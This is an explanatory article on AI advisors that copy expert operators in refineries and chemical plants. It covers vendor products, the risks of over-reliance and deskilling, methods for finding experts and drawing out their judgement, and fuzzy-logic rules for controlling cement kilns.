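# AI advisors that copy expert plant operators: building them, testing them, and the risks of over-reliance and lost skill

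## What an AI advisor for plant operators does

An AI advisor for plant operators is software that recommends a diagnosis or an action to the person running a refinery, chemical plant or power station, who then decides whether to act on it. Many products now on sale aim to give every operator on every shift the judgement of the plant's most experienced staff. Automatic control has handled steady operation in these plants for decades. People still handle most upsets, which are departures from normal operation that need a response, and the new software should help them do so.

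### A tank losing nitrogen pressure

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built an advisor for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. One of their upsets involves the methanol storage tank, where a layer of nitrogen keeps air away from the flammable liquid. As a pump draws methanol out to the rest of the plant, nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure in the tank falls.

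Instruments on the tank send pressure, level and flow readings to the distributed control system (DCS), the computer network that holds a plant's variables at their setpoints (the target values) and raises alarms. Normally the DCS automatically keeps the nitrogen flow at roughly 4 cubic metres an hour. In this upset, the automatic control fails, the pressure drops below a limit, and a low-pressure alarm appears on the screen of the panel operator, the person who runs a process unit from the control room. The operator acknowledges the alarm, opens the detailed diagram of the tank, works out what has gone wrong and looks up the written procedure. The fix is to switch the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and set the flow.

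Panel operators can't fix some faults from a screen. In another scenario on the same simulator, the cooling water to a heat exchanger fails. The panel operator has to call the supervisor, who sends out a field operator, someone who works among the equipment. Until the repair is done, the panel operator has to keep the reactor from overheating.

If nobody restores the nitrogen, the tank goes down a ladder that Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used to score people on the same simulator. Just below a pressure of 0.98 a little air has entered the tank, and below 0.975 they count its atmosphere as containing air. At 0.97 the plant goes into emergency shutdown, the last automatic layer, which stops the process whatever the operator is doing. The bottom rung is implosion, where the outside air crushes the tank. (They give no unit; the figures would fit bar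 or atmospheres.)

In this example, the advisor is a suggestion box on the same support screen as the alarm list and the procedures. It uses a probability model of the tank and first looks for readings that are unlikely to occur together, such as "automatic control is on" and "nitrogen flow is very low." It flags a conflict when the probability of seeing both readings together is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. It then tries out possible faults by assuming each one in the model. The diagnosis is a fault that seemed improbable beforehand but makes the conflict disappear when assumed, in this case a failed control valve.

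To choose a response, the model predicts the tank's state over the next ten minutes, one minute at a time. For each available action, it weighs the possible outcomes by their probability and cost (Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million), then picks the action with the best total. Here it recommends turning automatic control off and setting the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error on the simulator, narrows that to 5.6. The advisor shows this figure only if it falls within the first model's range. It also shows the operator the fault, its likely consequences and the recommended steps, which the operator must carry out.

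The advisor combines several readings to identify a cause and suggests a remedy that fits the current situation. None of the older aids does quite this. An alarm shows that one variable has crossed one limit, but gives no cause or remedy, and the simulated plant has 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Written procedures do give remedies, but they are written in advance for each alarm, and the operator has to find the right one and then work through the troubleshooting, the action and the monitoring. The automatic controller acts without the operator's approval, but only on the one variable that engineers assigned to it, and in this upset the controller itself has failed. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which describes the same kind of support panel, adds that it can display the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm has gone off.

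Mietkiewicz and colleagues present the shorter instructions as an advantage because they contain only the necessary actions. But most of what they omit is troubleshooting, through which an operator would have formed an independent opinion of the fault. That opinion matters because the advisor can be wrong. In a variant of the upset, the main nitrogen supply fails and the control valve is fine, but the model first diagnoses a failed control valve. Ten seconds later, with the flow still low, it changes the diagnosis and recommends starting the backup supply, which takes two minutes, and reducing pump power to slow the fall in pressure. The delay is harmless here because the model checks again so soon and has the true fault on its list. It might not correct itself if its builders had never listed the fault.

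### Four stages a machine can support

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the usual way to describe how much of a job like this the machine does. It divides the work into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do anything from none to all of each stage. The degree of automation is how much the machine does across all four.

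At the tank, the instruments and the DCS already gather nearly all the information. The advisor does much of the analysis and proposes a choice, and the operator does the rest, including taking the action. An ordinary controller covers all four stages, but only for a single variable and by a fixed rule. A plant can therefore raise its degree of automation without buying anything new, by letting the software take the action that the operator used to take. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging such a step mainly by its effect on operators' workload, complacency, skill and situation awareness (knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading).

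### The products on sale

Honeywell, a large American maker of control systems, has moved furthest along this chain in public. Its current line goes back to a project with the oil company Chevron. According to Digital Refining's *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes* (2024), the plan was to search historical records for alarm patterns and the operator actions that had returned the process to normal, then offer those actions as guidance.

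The Experion Operations Assistant, which came next, emphasizes forecasting. Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coking unit, which cracks the heaviest residue of crude oil into lighter products and solid coke. The company reported that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. By the commercial release, Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. Ten minutes of warning is useful when a tank is losing pressure. But five events are very few, and Honeywell's announcement gives no count of false warnings, so the accuracy of the forecasts still needs proper testing.

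In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, which includes the Operations Assistant and goes further by "making recommendations and automated decisions". The company demonstrated it on a live plant at the petrochemical producer Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of that year. The announcement is not entirely consistent about how mature the technology is. A Honeywell executive describes autonomous control rooms as already in production, while Borouge says its next step is more work to demonstrate the potential.

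Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives more detail on how the system works. One software agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still showing plausible values. Another uses machine learning on historical data to find unusual behaviour across the process, and a third follows fixed rules. A language model turns the site's written procedures into automated work instructions, or interviews an engineer where no procedure exists. Colin Hams, who manages the product, said the site's own experts verify every such situation before operators see it, because AI "can be flawed". This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the same experts whose departure is the reason for buying the system.

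Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes a rather different product with a similar name. The Ovation Virtual Advisor answers questions about the control system and guides staff through troubleshooting. It also raises alerts unprompted, but these concern controllers, workstations, software and the network. Going by Emerson's description, it would alert staff to a failing controller but not to a tank losing pressure for some other reason. Emerson leaves users responsible for validating its output.

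The Augmented Operator from ABB, the Swiss-Swedish engineering group, has three parts. One detects small deviations before an alarm, one finds similar past events and colleagues' notes on them, and one simulates the effect of a change the operator is considering. At the tank, an operator could simulate 5.6 cubic metres an hour before setting it. ABB claims the system makes decisions faster and more consistent across shifts.

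Beyond Limits, a Californian company that now trades as BeyondAI, started from the refinery's production plan when it built Refinery Advisor. Reynolds explains in *Refinery Advisor Solution Optimizes the Commercial Plan Using Cognitive Hybrid Intelligence*, an analyst's note based on a briefing by the company, that the system turns sensor data into simple states such as "above limit" or "volatile" and applies the process engineers' encoded knowledge to them every 15 minutes. That interval suits a unit that is drifting off its plan but is far too slow for the tank. The system also records when operators took the advice and when some constraint prevented them, which helps anyone evaluating it later. BeyondAI's *Operations Advisor* page offers the company's current product to the oil and gas, petrochemical, mining and utility industries. This product attaches what the firm calls a cognitive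 audit trail to each recommendation. BeyondAI names BP and QatarEnergy LNG among its customers.

Some plant owners build their own advisors. Evonik, the German chemicals group, uses a system called COMPAS at Marl and Antwerp to recommend energy-saving ways of running its separation columns, and reports about six percent less steam per unit of product in the first applications. Its builders trained models on more than a million simulated operating states instead of learning from operators, because plant records cover only a fraction of the states a plant can be in. The tank advisor also relies largely on physical equations. Since an advisor does not have to copy an expert, a buyer should ask which parts of a product do.

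The table compares these products across the last three stages. It omits gathering because the control system and its stored history do most of it in every case. The placements are based on the makers' own descriptions.

| Product | Analysing | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experion Operations Assistant | Forecasts events before the alarm | Mostly the operator | Operator |
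| Experion Cognition | Finds faulty sensors and process anomalies | Software, from instructions that site experts have checked | Operator or software, depending on the function |
| Ovation Virtual Advisor | Watches the health of the control system | Suggests troubleshooting steps | User |
| Augmented Operator | Detects deviations, finds similar past events | Operator, helped by simulation | Operator |
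| Refinery Advisor | Compares the unit with its production plan | Recommends corrections | Operator |
| COMPAS | Estimates efficiency under current conditions | Recommends an operating mode | Operator |

"Cognitive" is a vendor's label with no agreed technical meaning, so it doesn't help classify a product. Reynolds uses "cognitive AI" for methods designed to replicate human thought, and "cognitive hybrid intelligence" for encoded knowledge combined with statistical learning. Honeywell's "Cognition" covers small language models, machine learning and fixed rules. The method that produces each recommendation, and the material it draws on, are more useful for classifying a product.

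### Who decides

Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the Honeywell assistant asked users to confirm the action they wanted. Accounts from 2026 differ on whether a person approves the system's actions. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Graeme Laycock of Honeywell says that Experion Cognition makes changes the user has approved, that users can pause it, and that "the operator is still in control". But the preview based on Hams's presentation at the same users' meeting describes the system acting in closed loop, with no person between decision and action. Its example is the automatic replacement of a drifted sensor value with a calculated one.

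Both accounts may well be accurate, for different functions or settings. Still, the sensor example is riskier than it sounds. Suppose the software classifies the tank's pressure gauge as having drifted and substitutes its own estimate. Any controller that relies on that pressure now responds to the estimate, and so does the panel operator, who may never have approved the substitution. This prevents an upset if the estimate is good, but if the gauge was right all along, it hides a real upset from the operator.

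So whether the operator decides depends on how each function is configured at a site, and someone has to check each one. They need to find out whether the function can write to the control system, whether it waits for approval, what happens if nobody answers, and whether the screen distinguishes calculated values from measured ones. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American cybersecurity agency CISA published in December 2025 with partners from several other countries, covers AI in plant control more generally. It lists process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the significant risks.

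### Why plants buy them

Vendors cite retirement more often than any other reason for using these advisors. Hams said that about 40% of the current industrial workforce will retire within the next decade, and that differences in experience make performance vary by 10% to 25% from shift to shift. Honeywell promises in its announcement that less experienced operators will run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. ControlRooms, a smaller competitor, also describes knowledge "walking out the door" in its launch announcement, which Chemical Online carried in September 2026.

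Experienced people retire, and what they know is often not written down. The numbers are more doubtful, because they come from a company that sells a solution to the problem, Control Global's report of the talk gives no source for them, and the 40% refers to industrial workers in general, not panel operators. Independent figures for panel operators would be much better evidence. Without them, a plant can collect its own figures on how many of its panel operators will leave in the next five years, how long a replacement takes to qualify, and how much results on the same unit differ between shifts.

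The other common argument is that operators are overloaded. Hams said that an operator can supervise hundreds of variables in steady running but can actively follow only three to five during a startup or an upset, when manual interventions may rise from a few an hour to hundreds. Alarms add to the load by arriving faster than anyone can read them. Honeywell's chief executive, Vimal Kapur, argues more generally that people in places such as refineries can no longer keep up with the exceptions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

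Cleaning up the alarms, though, is an older and simpler remedy for alarm floods. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) reports a vendor's own success story, so it warrants some caution, but a reduction of more than 95% suggests that many of the alarms were unnecessary. Amazu and colleagues also found that prioritising alarms, without AI, reduced errors in their most alarm-heavy scenario. A plant with alarm floods may therefore waste money if it buys an advisor before cleaning up its alarms.

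A less emphasized motive is to increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities", as Honeywell expects Experion Cognition to do. In practice, this can mean fewer people looking after more equipment. That may make business sense, but it also leaves each operator less time to question any one recommendation.

Using an advisor carries two risks, over-reliance and deskilling. Over-reliance means following or trusting the advisor more than its accuracy in that situation warrants. It can lead to a commission error, acting on wrong advice, as when an operator keeps adjusting a healthy nitrogen valve because the advisor identified it as the fault. It can also lead to an omission error, missing a problem because the advisor did not flag it. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, happens more slowly. Amazu, Abbas and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Process Control Management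 in Control Rooms*, note that automation already leaves operators less involved in controlling the process by hand, and an advisor takes over some of the diagnosis as well. Experienced operators can lose skill this way, and newcomers who learn the job with the advisor always on may never acquire it, even though the plant will need them as its experts in ten years.

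## Choosing the experts and drawing out their judgement

An advisor that copies experts can be no better than the judgement its builders collect. Olyniec (2026), in *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps*, reports plant teams saying that the value of AI depends on capturing knowledge. But the same veteran can be excellent at one decision and little better than guessing at another, so builders need to identify the decisions first and then choose experts for each.

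### Which decisions are worth copying

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, and they settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

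One example is an operator who trims the temperature of a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a mixture by boiling it. If the bottom of the column is too cool, light material stays in the bottom product, and if it is too hot, the column wastes steam. Both conditions hold here, because the column responds in much the same way every time and an analyser shows the effect within the hour. Someone who has done this a thousand times is probably good at it. But the plant may have no reason to copy them, because an ordinary controller may already do the trimming well. Kahneman and Klein note that algorithms beat people in highly predictable settings, because people's attention lapses. The exceptions are more interesting, such as when a good operator distrusts the analyser and leaves the temperature alone.

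Setting a fuel blend is different if the laboratory reports the quality days later. The chemistry is regular, but by the time the result arrives the operator has made several more blends from other tanks and can't easily connect it to the original choice. The feedback may also mislead. If an operator always adds extra of the most expensive component to be safe, the blend passes and the habit looks justified, but nobody finds out that half as much would have been enough. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that teach wrong intuitions. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who tried to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A plant with good laboratory records would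 do better to fit a statistical model of blend quality to them than to copy an operator, because a model can pick up weak patterns and apply them consistently.

An emergency that comes once in a career, such as a power failure during a fire on the neighbouring unit, gives operators no stable pattern to learn and no chance to practise. Kahneman and Klein give the parallel of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The physics is still regular, so engineering calculations and simulator runs are better sources here than anyone's memory. An operator who has lived through such an emergency may describe the right response with total conviction, but confidence is a poor guide because people cannot feel the difference between a skilled intuition and a lucky or mistaken one. The operator's judgement is still useful in one way, because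 real experts often recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. An advisor needs some way of doing the same so that it can stop giving advice.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and believe it is typical. Builders should therefore apply the two conditions to each decision separately. Good candidates are upsets that recur often enough for operators to learn from them, whose outcomes operators see soon afterwards, and that some operators still handle better than others.

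### Finding the people who make them well

Plants tend to equate expertise with long service. Automation World's *Think Like an Operator*, written by a firm that connects control systems, anticipates AI with the judgement of someone who has spent 20 years on the plant floor. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) warn that years of service and rank do not reflect performance as well as an organisation would like. A skilled junior may never get the chance to show their ability. Availability also distorts the choice, because senior people are often too busy for long interviews and some of the best performers don't enjoy talking.

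Studies outside process plants support the warning. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, for example, found no clear difference in accuracy by age, title, employer or previous work as an adviser among 76 participants who made judgements about the Great Barrier Reef.

An expert's reputation partly reflects seniority. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops for 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and quarantine. Participants rated how well they and their peers would do on factual questions from their own field, then answered them. The ratings rose with years of experience, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between reputation and accuracy was not statistically significant in any workshop, but the groups had only 13 to 25 people, too few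 to detect a moderate link reliably. After discussion, better-regarded participants tended to give more accurate answers in five of the six workshops. In some workshops, participants hardly knew each other and had to rate their peers from a brief introduction.

Members of a control-room crew have watched each other handle upsets for years, which ought to make their opinions of one another more useful. Klein's own field relies on this kind of peer judgement. A fire captain counts as an expert if colleagues say a particular fire would have spread less with that captain in charge. Nominations are therefore a reasonable start, provided each one comes with an incident the interviewer can check, such as "Mara caught the flooding column in March", and not just general praise such as "Mara is the best we have".

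Production figures reflect the conditions a shift inherits as well as the operator's skill, so they are less objective than they look. An average crew running light, clean crude can easily outproduce a better crew running heavy crude. Gradual fouling of a heat exchanger makes the last week before cleaning look badly run. A shift can also improve its own figures by pushing a unit hard and leave the next shift to deal with the consequences. Automation World's article gives a similar example, in which Plant A may have outperformed Plant B last month because Plant B had a new raw material supplier or because a thunderstorm hit its power. Honeywell's figure for the effect of experience on shift performance has the same problem.

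Luck is easier to check than feedstock as an explanation for one operator's better results. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) test the hypothesis that experts differ only through random influences by scrambling expert panels at random to see what chance alone would produce. To adapt this method to a plant, an analyst can take a year of shifts with similar feed, reassign the operators' names at random a few thousand times, and count how often the shuffled names produce a performance gap between operators as wide as the real one. If this happens often, the top operator may have been lucky. If it almost never happens, something lasting separates the operators, though the cause could be that one of them mostly works days, when the engineers are around to help.

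### Scoring judgement without a right answer

It is fairer to give every candidate the same cases. When an instructor has put a known fault into a simulator, the plant can just count correct diagnoses. For many decisions, though, nobody knows the right answer. *Empirical assessment of expertise* proposes a measure for this situation, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio. An expert should respond differently to cases that differ, and should respond the same way when the same case comes up again:

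CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a person's answers vary between different cases, and inconsistency is how much they vary between repeats of the same case. In this invented example, the cases are three recorded states of a column. Mara and Piet each see every case twice, weeks apart and with the dates hidden so that they don't remember their first answer. Each time, they say by what percentage they would raise the steam.

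| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 6, 7 |
| Piet | 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 |

Both have an overall average of 3.5. Mara's averages for the three cases are 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5. The squares of their distances from 3.5 add up to 18. Multiplying this sum by two, because she saw each case twice, and dividing by two, which is one less than the number of cases, gives a discrimination of 18. Each of her six answers lies 0.5 from the average for its case. The squares of these distances add up to 1.5, and dividing by three, for the three repeats, gives an inconsistency of 0.5. Her ratio is 18 ÷ 0.5, or 36.

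The same steps give Piet a discrimination of 2 and an inconsistency of 4.5, so his ratio is 0.44, which means his answers depend more on the day he gives them than on the column.

The ratio's weakness is that the calculation never uses the correct answer. Mara would still score 36 if the column needed less steam in every case, by exactly the amounts she wanted to add. An operator who has relied on a faulty gauge for years could do just as well. *Empirical assessment of expertise* therefore presents the ratio as a partial definition of expertise.

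In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Flying may have taught the pilots little about judging weather, or the score may have missed what they had learned. Either way, a plant shouldn't choose its experts on this score alone. A low score is a good reason to consider someone else, but a high scorer's judgements still need to be checked against outcomes.

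Inconsistency also matters when copying experts. Kahneman and Klein recount an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A model of Piet might therefore outperform Piet, but the same consistency means that a model of Mara with the direction wrong would be wrong every time.

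### One upset, taken apart

Experts asked "How do you deal with a flooding column?" usually repeat the written procedure. Klein and MacGregor's critical decision method instead starts from one real incident. It grew out of interviews with fire commanders, who rarely compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of a typical response, sometimes ran it through in their heads, and acted if it seemed workable. If an interviewer asks such a person to rank five alternatives, the answer will describe a comparison the person never made.

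In an invented example, Mara runs a column whose top vapour passes through a condenser cooled by large fans. One night the column floods, meaning vapour rises so fast that it keeps liquid from draining off the trays inside.

The first step is to choose an incident where experience made the difference and a newcomer might well have failed. Klein and MacGregor usually look for one from the previous three months, although they found that people still remember critical incidents clearly after a year or more. Incidents in which the expert made mistakes are welcome. Routine cases are less useful because the skill has become automatic, and so are completely novel ones, because the expert was a novice too. Mara then tells the whole story once, and the interviewer interrupts only to clarify.

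Next they build a timeline. Klein and MacGregor had people draw a map of the scene, and Mara could sketch the column instead. Unlike a fire service, a plant has a DCS that keeps a history of readings, so the interviewer can check Mara's times against it. Heavy rain starts at 02:10. By 02:14 the rain has overcooled the condenser and the column pressure is falling, so Mara slows the fans. At 02:20 an alarm signals a low liquid level at the bottom of the column, and she cuts the steam. At 02:28 she cuts the feed as well. The column is back to normal by 02:50.

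Then the interviewer goes through the decision points, the moments when somebody could reasonably have acted differently, and asks what Mara noticed, what she was trying to achieve, and what else she could have done. Klein and MacGregor also ask how a less experienced person might have behaved, which is often the most revealing question. A newcomer would have responded to the low-level alarm by closing the outlet valve to keep liquid in. Mara knew the liquid was stuck on the trays because the pressure difference between the bottom and the top of the column was rising.

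It also comes out that she started watching the pressure when she heard rain on the control-room roof. No instrument records that sound, so a model trained only on operators' logged actions could not learn the cue.

The last step is to ask the expert "what if" questions. If the night had been dry, Mara would have looked for a fault in the fan controls. If the level had fallen but the pressure difference had stayed flat, she would have suspected the level gauge and left the steam alone. The builder learns from these answers when each response no longer applies, which the story alone doesn't show.

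| Time | Cues | Goal | Options | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Rain on the roof, pressure slipping | Hold the pressure and keep the product pure | **Slow the fans**, or wait | Heavy rain overcools this condenser |
| 02:20 | Low level at the bottom, pressure difference rising | As before, and drain the trays | **Cut the steam**, or close the outlet valve | Less vapour lets the liquid fall |
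| 02:28 | Pressure difference still rising, tray temperatures erratic | Stop the flooding and give up on purity for now | **Cut the feed and divert the product**, or cut the steam further | The first steam cut was working too slowly |

Bold type marks what Mara did. Klein and MacGregor distinguish new information that elaborates a goal, as at 02:20, from new information that replaces it, as at 02:28. Interviewers can easily miss a replaced goal. This matters greatly because an advisor that kept protecting the product's purity after 02:28 would make the wrong recommendations, however well it had copied Mara's earlier actions.

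### Thinking aloud and watching a shift

The method depends on memory, and people best remember what was vivid or recent. A builder can avoid this by having operators think aloud while they deal with a fault in a simulator. Several people can then face the same case, even one the plant has never had. But Klein and MacGregor point out that people do familiar tasks quickly and automatically, so they have little to say about them. Describing a wordless impression can distort it, and an interviewer who keeps asking "why" encourages people to give reasons they never had. The simulator also limits what operators can notice, and Mara's would probably not include the rain on the roof.

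An observer who sits beside an operator on shift can notice things that nobody would think to mention, such as a phone call to the field operator or a glance at the weather. But upsets can't be scheduled, so the observer may sit through weeks of steady running, and an operator in the middle of an upset has no time to explain it. Observation is most useful early on, for learning the unit and its vocabulary before the interviews.

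The approaches also work together. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues had 102 anaesthesiologists work through realistic simulated emergencies and interviewed them to draw out their decisions. A plant could do the same on a smaller scale, using interviews about real incidents to find the cues and the simulator to test the answers to "what if" questions. If Mara says she would leave the steam alone when the pressure difference is flat, the instructor can set up that case and see whether she does.

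### How much experts leave out

The best figures on omissions come from surgery. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) used film of three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of steps. The surgeons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% with structured prompting.

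Careful interviewing therefore recovered much of the full list but still missed a third of it. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers drew up that list by interviewing surgeons, and it would leave out any step that no surgeon mentioned. We can't estimate a rate for control rooms from a handful of surgeons and one short procedure. Still, the poor coverage of decisions is discouraging, because decisions are what an advisor should copy. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) cites research from a variety of fields suggesting that experts often omit critical information about their judgements.

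The surgical study did not test thinking aloud in a simulator or observation at work, so it doesn't show how they compare with interviews. A plant can measure what Mara's account omits with fairly little effort by having a competent operator from another unit follow it literally in the simulator. Every point where that operator has to stop and ask is something she left out. Asking Mara whether the table is complete is a weaker check. Klein and MacGregor cite research in which people overestimated how complete the structure in front of them was.

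Some psychologists have argued that part of a skill can't be put into words. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simulated systems, including a sugar factory. Practice made them better at control but no better at answering written questions about the system. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also talked aloud as they worked. If the same holds in a real plant, the best operator's explanation may leave out what makes them the best, and better questions won't necessarily draw it out.

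*Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offered a simpler explanation for why better controllers sometimes gave worse answers. People who control a system well bring it to its target and keep it there, so they see fewer of the ways it can move from one state to another and do badly on questions about those moves. Two experiments supported this explanation, but only under certain conditions. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) returned to the sugar factory task and found little evidence for a strong split between what people can do and what they can say.

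These replies weaken the case that experts have knowledge they can't express, and so does evidence from outside the laboratory. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in newborn intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. When researchers asked about specific cases, they identified a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. An expert who says "I just knew" may therefore only need to be asked about a particular case.

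Buchner and colleagues' explanation implies that an operator who always keeps the column steady may know little about how it behaves when it is unsteady. Builders should therefore also interview people who have let it flood.

### When two good operators disagree

The builder may not hear about a disagreement between experts. Klein and MacGregor note that experts are sometimes unwilling to contradict each other for professional reasons, which makes their public statements less informative. Interviewers should therefore collect each person's answer in private before any meeting. In a procedure that would transfer well, Burgman and colleagues had participants answer alone, see everyone's answers, discuss the differences, and answer alone again. The average accuracy of individual answers improved in every workshop, and the group's average was about as good as, or better than, the answer of its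 best-regarded member.

Averaging experts' answers suits quantities, such as how many minutes remain before a tank runs empty, but it can be dangerous with actions. If one operator would cut the steam by 8% and another would raise it by 8%, the average is to leave the steam unchanged, which neither recommended.

Discussion may well reveal that the two experts had different situations in mind. Suppose Jonas, who is as good as Mara, would have kept the feed running at 02:28 and cut the steam further. Mara is assuming that the tank for impure product has room, as it usually does on weeknights. Jonas is thinking of weekends, when the tank is often full and the column has nowhere to divert its product. Both are right, so the builder should keep both answers, each with its condition and the name of the person who gave it, and the advisor should check the tank's level before recommending either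 one.

When experts agree on the situation but choose different responses, the plant should try to settle the disagreement by testing. Engineers can run both responses in a simulator from the same starting point, after confirming that it reproduces past floods in the column. Past records may also help if operators have used both responses, but operators probably chose the feed cut in the worse floods, which would make it look less effective than it is. Engineers can try each response on the unit itself, within agreed limits, for small adjustments in steady running, but they should not do this in an emergency.

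If no safe test exists, the builder has to leave the question open. The advisor can show both options with the reasons for each, or tell the operator to call the supervisor. Siding with whoever has been there longest would make seniority the deciding factor again. The builder should keep a record of the dispute, because it will come up again when testers need an answer to score the advisor against.

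## Building an advisor from what experts say

After the interviews, the builder has to turn Mara's table of cues, goals and reasons into a form the advisor can use. The builder can write the entries as rules, build them into a diagram of causes and costs, or store them as text for a language model to look up. This choice affects how easily an expert can check the advice, how many situations it covers, and how much work it takes to keep it correct.

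### Rules copied from kiln operators

Rules stay closest to what Mara said. One rule might be "if the level at the bottom is low and the pressure difference is rising, cut the steam", and another might be "if the level is low but the pressure difference is flat, suspect the gauge and leave the steam alone". Words like "low" are hard to define. If the builder defines a low level as anything under 30%, the advisor recommends a full cut at 29.9% and no cut at 30.1%, which no sensible operator would do. Fuzzy logic avoids this jump by letting a condition be partly true. A level of 32% might count as low to a degree of 0.4, and the rule then contributes 0.4 of its usual cut.

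The classic industrial example is the cement kiln, a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns slowly while a flame at its lower end heats limestone, clay and sand into clinker, the raw form of cement. Instruments can't reliably measure the hottest part of the kiln, and a mistake there shows up in the clinker only after a long delay. Engineers had tried since the mid-1960s to control kilns with mathematical models, but the results were "rather disappointing" (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*). In the 1970s Holmblad and Østergaard, at the Danish company F. L. Smidth, copied the operators instead.

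The operators' rules were already partly written down. *Fuzzy Supervisory Control* (Jantzen, 1998) reprints part of a 1972 textbook for kiln operators that uses words such as "low", "OK" and "slightly". For example, if the burning zone is OK but the oxygen and the back-end temperature are both low, the operator should speed up the exhaust fan and then add fuel. When everything is OK, the textbook advises doing nothing, but also staying watchful and not getting overconfident, and only the advice to do nothing can be programmed.

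UNIDO's *Kiln Control* (1980), a seminar paper by an engineer from the same company, works through a simplified version with two measurements. Free lime is lime that has not reacted, so a high value means the clinker needs more heat. Torque is the load on the motor that turns the kiln, and it usually falls as the burning zone cools. Three descriptions of each measurement give nine rules, which change the fuel by these amounts in litres an hour:

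| | Torque rising | Torque steady | Torque dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free lime high | 0 | +150 | +300 |
| Free lime OK | −150 | 0 | +150 |
| Free lime low | −300 | −150 | 0 |

In the paper's example, the lime reading counts as high to a degree of 0.85 and as OK to 0.07, while the torque counts as steady to 0.75 and as dropping to 0.08. These degrees measure how well a word fits the reading and are not probabilities, so they needn't add up to 1. The rule for high lime and steady torque is only as true as its weaker condition, 0.75, so it contributes 0.75 × 150, or about 113 litres an hour. High lime with dropping torque contributes 0.08 × 300, or 24, and OK lime with dropping torque contributes 0.07 × 150, or about 11. The other rules add nothing, so the total increase is 148 litres an hour.

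The kiln computer made this change itself, so it was a controller. An advisor could do the same arithmetic but only show the operator "+148".

The operators supplied the rules, but engineers drew the curves that turn a lime reading into "high, 0.85" and chose how to combine the rules. Holmblad and Østergaard's article, which Ostergaard and Gadeberg quote, combines them differently. Each rule contributes an area, and the output is the value that divides the total area in half. In the article's example, an oxygen reading of 1.21% counts as OK to degree 0.99 and as low to degree 0.42, and the resulting advice is to cut coal by 0.105 tonnes an hour. An expert who approves the wording of every rule has not yet approved advice like this, so the builder should also show the expert the numbers the rules produce for familiar cases.

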